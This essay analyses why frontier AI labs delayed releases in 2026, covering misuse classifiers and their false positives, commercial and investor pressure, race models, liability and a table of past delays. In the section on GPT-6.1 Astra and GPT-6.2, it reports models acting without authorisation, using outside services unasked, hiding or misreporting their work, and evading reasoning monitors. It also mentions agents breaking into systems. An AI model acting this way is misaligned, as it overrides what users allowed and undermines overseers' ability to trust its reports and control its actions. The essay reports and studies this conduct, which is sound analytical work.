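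OpenAI and Anthropic require phishing-resistant logins, which should stop most thieves but don't prevent a verified user from lending, renting out or misusing the account. The labs depend on monitoring to catch this, and misuse is hardest to spot when the customer is a tester who attacks client systems every day.

### Honest work that gets blocked

Safeguards also fail when they block people doing nothing wrong. Under the standard settings, a programmer checking whether a flaw in their own company's software is real will almost always run into the refusals behind that 2.4%. OpenAI admitted before the release that it expected Astra's safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend". The interruptions could also affect long-running agent jobs and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

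OpenAI had already tightened its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, which blocked roughly ten times as much "potentially harmful" activity as earlier models. The company didn't say how much of the additional blocked activity was actually harmful. It let users retry blocked requests on a weaker model.

At launch, Fable 5 fell back to an older model in just under 5% of sessions. Because attackers are rare, most of these interruptions probably affected harmless users. Suppose that one session in 1,000 was malicious. Out of 100,000 sessions, roughly 5,000 would have fallen back, and at most 100 of those could have been malicious, so at least 98% of the interruptions would have affected harmless users. No classifier can avoid this entirely when nearly everyone it checks is innocent. The new classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and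 debugging.

The published false-positive figures also leave out much of what security professionals complain about. Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier blocks something it wasn't meant to block. But Anthropic intends to block penetration testing, bug bounty work and exploit development on Fable, even though it acknowledges that legitimate professionals do this work daily. If the classifier blocks a tester who has a signed contract from the client, the refusal doesn't count as an error.

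Better classifiers can evidently reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because it was better at hacking, yet reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than the less capable Opus 5 had. Fable 5.2 then cut the number of blocked security requests further. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones, but that result covers all subjects, not hacking in particular. However, the attacks that still get through do more harm with each new model.

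### Safeguards that a lab judged too weak

When Anthropic announced its pause on new releases on 30 November, Amodei blamed the company's misuse classifiers. The company had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). This admission is more persuasive than most of what labs publish about their own safeguards because it went against the company's commercial interest.

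Only three weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and described its safeguards as just as robust as before. The two statements are compatible because the same safeguards can be adequate for one model and inadequate for a stronger one. If a stronger model is protected by the same classifier, each jailbreak gives an attacker more capability, so a failure rate that was tolerable for Fable 5.2 may be too high for its successor. A lab therefore can't prove its safeguards once and rely on them for later models. The pause also isn't evidence that the safeguards on Anthropic's current models are failing.

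Amodei's statement is of little use to other labs because it doesn't separate hacking from other kinds of misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and doesn't give the classifiers' score or the score they needed. When OpenAI approved Astra's safeguards in September, it didn't give a passing score either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's classifiers were better than Anthropic's or its standard was lower.

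## Whether commercial pressure leaves room for delay

Anthropic paused its launches in November, when it could instead have lowered its standard for misuse classifiers. A lab that delays a model immediately loses money, and the hospitals and companies it protects from break-ins will never know and won't pay for the protection. Sceptics conclude that competition will push labs to release models too early, despite their safety rules.

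### What a lab loses by waiting

The most obvious loss from a delay is revenue, but the lab loses only the extra money the new model would have brought in, because customers keep paying for its older models. A lab with many products can bear this loss more easily. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna a week before it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so it had other new models to sell.

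Labs now replace their models so quickly that even a short delay matters. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's last two upgrades of Fable came after 85 and 68 days. A six-week delay therefore uses up about half of a model's time as its maker's best. Rivals may also gain more in those six weeks than they used to. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If its rivals have sped up as much, they advance as far in six weeks as they did in twelve a year earlier.

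Delaying a release can lose a lab more than a few weeks' revenue, because some customers who switch to a competitor never come back. In mid-November, four models from three companies were within six points on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second with 62. The OpenAI model cost an average of about $4 per task, and the Anthropic model cost $26.54. Customers tired of waiting for one company's model can find a similar one elsewhere, perhaps for less. But a disappointing launch also drives customers away. Matt Shumer, a well-known entrepreneur, called GPT-6.2 Astra basically unusable eight minutes after it came out.

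Investors add pressure, especially before a share sale. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, so a 1% lower share price would have cost it $810 million. Amodei announced the company's delays on 30 November, after it had raised the money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against shareholders' returns, but shareholders who dislike the result can sell.

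Staff have their own reasons to want a release. Researchers gain prestige when people use and admire their models, and many own shares in the lab. A lab that keeps shelving their work may lose them to a competitor.

All these costs fall on the lab, while most of the damage from a hacking model falls on other people.

### A six-week delay in invented figures

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab would earn an extra $50 million in profit for every week its new model was on sale. Waiting six weeks would let defenders patch enough flaws to prevent $4 billion of damage. The lab would bear 5% of any damage through lawsuits and lost business. Now suppose a rival releases an equally capable model at the start of the six weeks. Attackers can use that one instead, so the lab's delay would prevent only a tenth as much damage, and some of its customers would leave for good.

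| | No rival | A rival ships anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Profit lost during the six weeks | $300 million | $300 million |
| Later profit lost because customers switched | None | $500 million |
| Damage that the delay prevents | $4 billion | $400 million |
| The lab's 5% of that damage | $200 million | $20 million |
| What the lab loses overall by waiting | $100 million | $780 million |
| Share of the damage at which waiting would pay | 7.5% | 200% |

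Without a rival, the lab prefers to release the model even though waiting would save everyone else $3.8 billion. Courts could fix this fairly easily, because the lab would wait if it had to bear 7.5% of the damage instead of 5%.

With a rival on the market, making the lab pay for every break-in would not be enough. It would give up $800 million to prevent $400 million of damage. (For society as a whole the delay may still be worthwhile, since the $500 million that the lab loses from switching customers goes mostly to the rival.)

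The rival is presumably making the same calculation. If each company could rely on the other to wait, no customers would switch, and both would be roughly back in the left-hand column. At 5% they would both still rather ship, but at 10% they would both rather wait. Even if liability made both labs prefer to wait, each would fear that the other will ship first unless they had an agreement. An agreement without liability would require both to wait when they would rather ship. The figures are made up, and the result depends heavily on how many customers leave and how good the rival's model is.

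*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a similar problem mathematically. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, but care slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and a disaster is more likely if the winner was careless. Teams take more risks when they would hate a rival's victory almost as much as a disaster. More surprisingly, they also take more risks when they know how skilled every team is, because a team that knows its lead is small will take less care in order to stay ahead.

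AI labs publish test scores with every release, so they are close to this full-information case. Some also badly want certain rivals not to win. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), argued that stopping alone is a bad bet if you think things have an 80% chance of going well when you build AI quickly and only a 60% chance when somebody else does. The arithmetic is correct, but people at every lab can believe that their own lab has the better odds.

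The race model also fits the sale of hacking models less well because it has one finish and one winner, whereas a lab that is beaten in September can be ahead again in November. Losing a round costs a lab money but doesn't end the company, so the lab has more room for care than the model implies. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competing companies can also cooperate on safety, and that this is more likely if they trust one another, share the gains and losses, and don't lose much when a partner cheats. Few of these conditions hold when customers can switch within days.

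### Exceptions for what rivals do

Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for a kind of danger if another developer releases a model that is High or Critical in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

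This makes some sense, because strict safeguards on one model protect fewer people when attackers can use another. But it is easy to have stronger safeguards than a developer with hardly any, and if every lab had such a clause, the least careful one could lead all the others to weaken theirs. Z.ai may already have met the condition with GLM-5.3, whose safeguards failed against simple tricks most of the time in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the exception, since it would have had to announce doing so, and it gave Astra stronger safeguards than Astra's predecessor.

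Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause alone. The new version separated the steps Anthropic would take regardless of what others did from those it recommended for the whole industry. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were racing ahead.

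Anthropic's other reasons were that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done little to regulate AI, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security by itself. According to Time, Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Chris Painter of METR told Time that without the old thresholds, the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that raised alarm. Anthropic's reasoning is sound for a lab whose rivals will release their models regardless, but Anthropic gives too little weight to how its promise to stop affected those rivals. A lab has less to fear from stopping at a certain point if it believes its main competitor will stop there too.

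Nine months later, Anthropic still delayed a training run on its own. It had the top-scoring public model at the time, so the decision fits the exception for a leader. Dropping the promise didn't end unilateral delays, but a lab that isn't leading may find it much harder to delay on its own.

### From days of testing to announced delays

In 2025 commercial pressure seemed to be leaving less time for safety testing. The Financial Times reported that April that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangers, down from months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said they found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. People who knew about the tests blamed competition with other companies. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

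Since then OpenAI has postponed three models at least partly for safety reasons. The first was the open-weight model it eventually released as gpt-oss. AINews reports that OpenAI delayed it twice in the summer of 2025, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI announced the second delay even though Moonshot had released its own large model, Kimi K2, just hours earlier, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The other two were Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026.

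The change probably has more to do with the models' abilities than with any weakening of competition. Testers in 2025 were mostly looking for dangers that might appear, and by the following summer OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. Labs aren't releasing models less often, though. At the current rate, a six-month test like the one for GPT-4 would last longer than two generations of OpenAI's best model.

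### The delays so far

| Model or decision | Stated cause | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Fake text and other misuse | Nine months until the full release | Others had rebuilt it by then; OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse |
| First Claude (2022) | Safety research first, and fear of speeding up the race | About a year from training to release | OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime |
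| OpenAI's open-weight model (2025) | More safety testing | About two months after the first postponement | OpenAI released it in August as gpt-oss |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Finding and exploiting software flaws | 63 days until a public model of the same class | Anthropic still restricts access to Mythos models |
| Astra (August 2026) | Possible Critical hacking ability | Four weeks from first finding to release | OpenAI sold it with exploit writing blocked |
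| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Unauthorised actions and misreporting | 50 days from the announcement to the next version | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
| Anthropic's launches (November 2026) | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | Until the classifiers improve | Not yet known |
| Internal use of an Anthropic model (2026) | More testing and stronger monitoring needed | Until Anthropic had strengthened its controls | Anthropic limited its use in the meantime |
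| Training of Anthropic's next model (November 2026) | Security of the weights, and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic may extend it |

The lengths in the table measure different things. Anthropic had finished the first Claude when it held it back, but the model it expects to start training in January doesn't exist yet. Release dates can also be unclear. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

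### Three decisions at Anthropic

Press reports of Anthropic's announcement on 30 November contradict one another. Eadicicco described a pause in releases. Ortutay and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, led with a delay in training. Johnson combined the two into a six-week delay to the release of one model. Amodei's essay describes three separate decisions.

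First, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, pushing back some launches. Second, it delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited the model's use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring. Third, according to a passage by Amodei that StanislavKrym reproduces, the company postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Only this third delay is six weeks long. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it, and the company may extend it if progress by January is too slow.

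Of the three decisions, the paused launches do the most to keep new hacking tools from the public. The training delay affects a model that probably would not have gone on sale for months anyway. The delay may still help indirectly, since Anthropic wants the time partly so it can make its weights harder to steal.

People disagree about how much the training delay slows Anthropic down. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on their later training anyway. According to a footnote in the essay, which TechCrunch reported and Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes, smaller research projects are continuing and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

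Lifland and his colleagues tried to estimate how much the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous abilities. Their model gives a median of only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues, though they think this is slightly too low. Customers pay for much the same abilities that critics worry about, so if the estimate is even roughly right, the delay is weak evidence that labs can bear expensive delays. However, the product built on this training run could still arrive six weeks late, which would matter commercially.

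Anthropic's staff changes look like a bigger commercial sacrifice, because people moved to safety work can't also be improving the next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

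### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that the model didn't follow instructions closely enough, used other companies' tools and services without asking and in ways its task didn't call for, and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done.

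OpenAI's main worry was that the model would take actions nobody asked for, not that hackers would misuse it, though headlines about "security concerns" made this sound like the Astra decision in August. The company was already selling one Critical model to the public behind safeguards against hackers. Those safeguards do less against a model that acts without being asked, since it can do harm even when every customer is honest.

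The delay was short. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on the original date. OpenAI kept working on the rest of the series, and on 26 October it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra that included tests for deceiving users and attacking planted targets.

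It is less clear what made GPT-6.2 acceptable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's own account, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this fault in a section called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to jailbreak, so it changed which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

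OpenAI therefore seems to have compared GPT-6.2 mainly with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, and to have relied on monitoring and other safeguards to deal with the remaining faults. That is reasonable if Astra was safe enough, because replacing it with a model that behaves about as well adds little risk. But misreporting was one reason GPT-6.1 was stopped, and on one measure of misreporting GPT-6.2 was worse than the September model, though presumably better than GPT-6.1.

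Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since tests become less reliable as models get better at recognising them. He has a point, and GPT-6.2 Astra can also do more than GPT-6 Astra, so the same rate of bad behaviour could cause more harm. A company determined to release only models that behaved better than the last one would have waited longer.

### What makes waiting worthwhile

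Liability gives labs a reason to wait if victims can trace an attack to a model and win in court. In the invented example, the lab would bear 5% of the damage if victims traced 10% of attacks to its model and won half of those cases. If they traced 15% and still won half, the lab would bear 7.5%, the share at which waiting pays as long as no rival ships.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state wins, labs will have good reason to be more careful with models in testing. The effect on release dates would probably be smaller, because after a release a criminal usually carries out the attack, and the lab can blame that person.

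In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", even if they have complied with AI legislation. A company's internal warnings matter a great deal under such a rule. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. If the company had released it anyway and it had broken into somebody's systems, a court could have read those concerns as evidence of carelessness. (The same rule might tempt a less scrupulous lab not to write its worries down.)

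Governments can also make an early release expensive. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June cost Anthropic 19 days of sales, almost half as many as a six-week delay would have, and the company couldn't choose the dates or plan for them. OpenAI announced its decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were to meet President Trump. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The timing of the announcement was convenient for OpenAI, though the company may also have had good reasons for the delay.

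A lab's reputation matters most to the people it wants to hire and keep. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of leading labs signed a letter in July asking for the means to slow down AI development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. A chief executive therefore has to please staff who want the option to slow down as well as staff who want their work released. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

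Public criticism may encourage gestures more than sacrifices, since outsiders can see an announcement but can't easily measure what the company gives up. Still, the criticism made Anthropic say publicly what it was delaying and why, and staff would know if the company broke its word.

Amodei has a more hopeful theory, which he calls the race to the top. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. If this works for delayed releases too, a lab that waits loses some sales but makes it easier for its rivals to wait next time.

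The evidence that one company can pull others toward better practices is mostly Amodei's own word. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and a White House accord has since encouraged similar steps across the industry, but the accord may have had other causes. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits mention a practice partly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much candidates care. He also objects that a company has to stay near the front to pull others up, and that racing to stay there speeds everyone else up. Amodei admits the tension, but says the method works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

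In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) blamed commercial incentives for "a race to the bottom" and proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would let developers spend time on safety work without losing their commercial advantage. If two competing labs both wait, neither loses customers to the other. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, with good reason, since they usually do so to raise prices.

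### Did waiting cost anyone customers?

The first Claude is the most likely case of a delay that hurt a lab commercially. Anthropic trained it in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly became the company that most people associated with AI. Anthropic didn't offer Claude to the public until March 2023. Amodei has since said that Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting. Nobody can be sure, because Anthropic was small, had no consumer product, and might have launched Claude badly. If he is right, the loss was enormous, but it didn't ruin the company, which went on to hold the largest initial share sale on record.

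OpenAI gave up very little by delaying GPT-2 because it had no product to sell at the time. It is harder to judge how much Anthropic lost by restricting Mythos for 63 days. Anthropic lost whatever the public would have paid for the model in that time, but it kept selling its other models and may not have had the computing power to serve many more customers. Customers don't seem to have had a comparable public model to use instead in the first weeks.

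OpenAI may have lost some ground by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored three points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released eight days earlier. OpenAI also charged 20% less for it than for GPT-6 Astra, and companies with a clear lead don't usually cut prices. But the new price matched Anthropic's, so OpenAI might have had to make the cut even without the delay, and developers' complaints about the model had little to do with its timing.

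Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, according to Nolan, and closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, according to Ortutay. One day's trading is poor evidence that investors liked the delays. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which may have impressed buyers more than Amodei's caution did. But the price would probably not have risen so much if shareholders had expected the delays to drive away many customers.

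None of these companies has published figures that separate customers lost to a delay from customers lost for other reasons. The known cases also make delays look less expensive than they are, because labs are more likely to delay a model when they can afford to. A lab that decided it couldn't afford a delay would release the model, and outsiders would learn of the decision only if an insider told them, as OpenAI's testers told the Financial Times in 2025.
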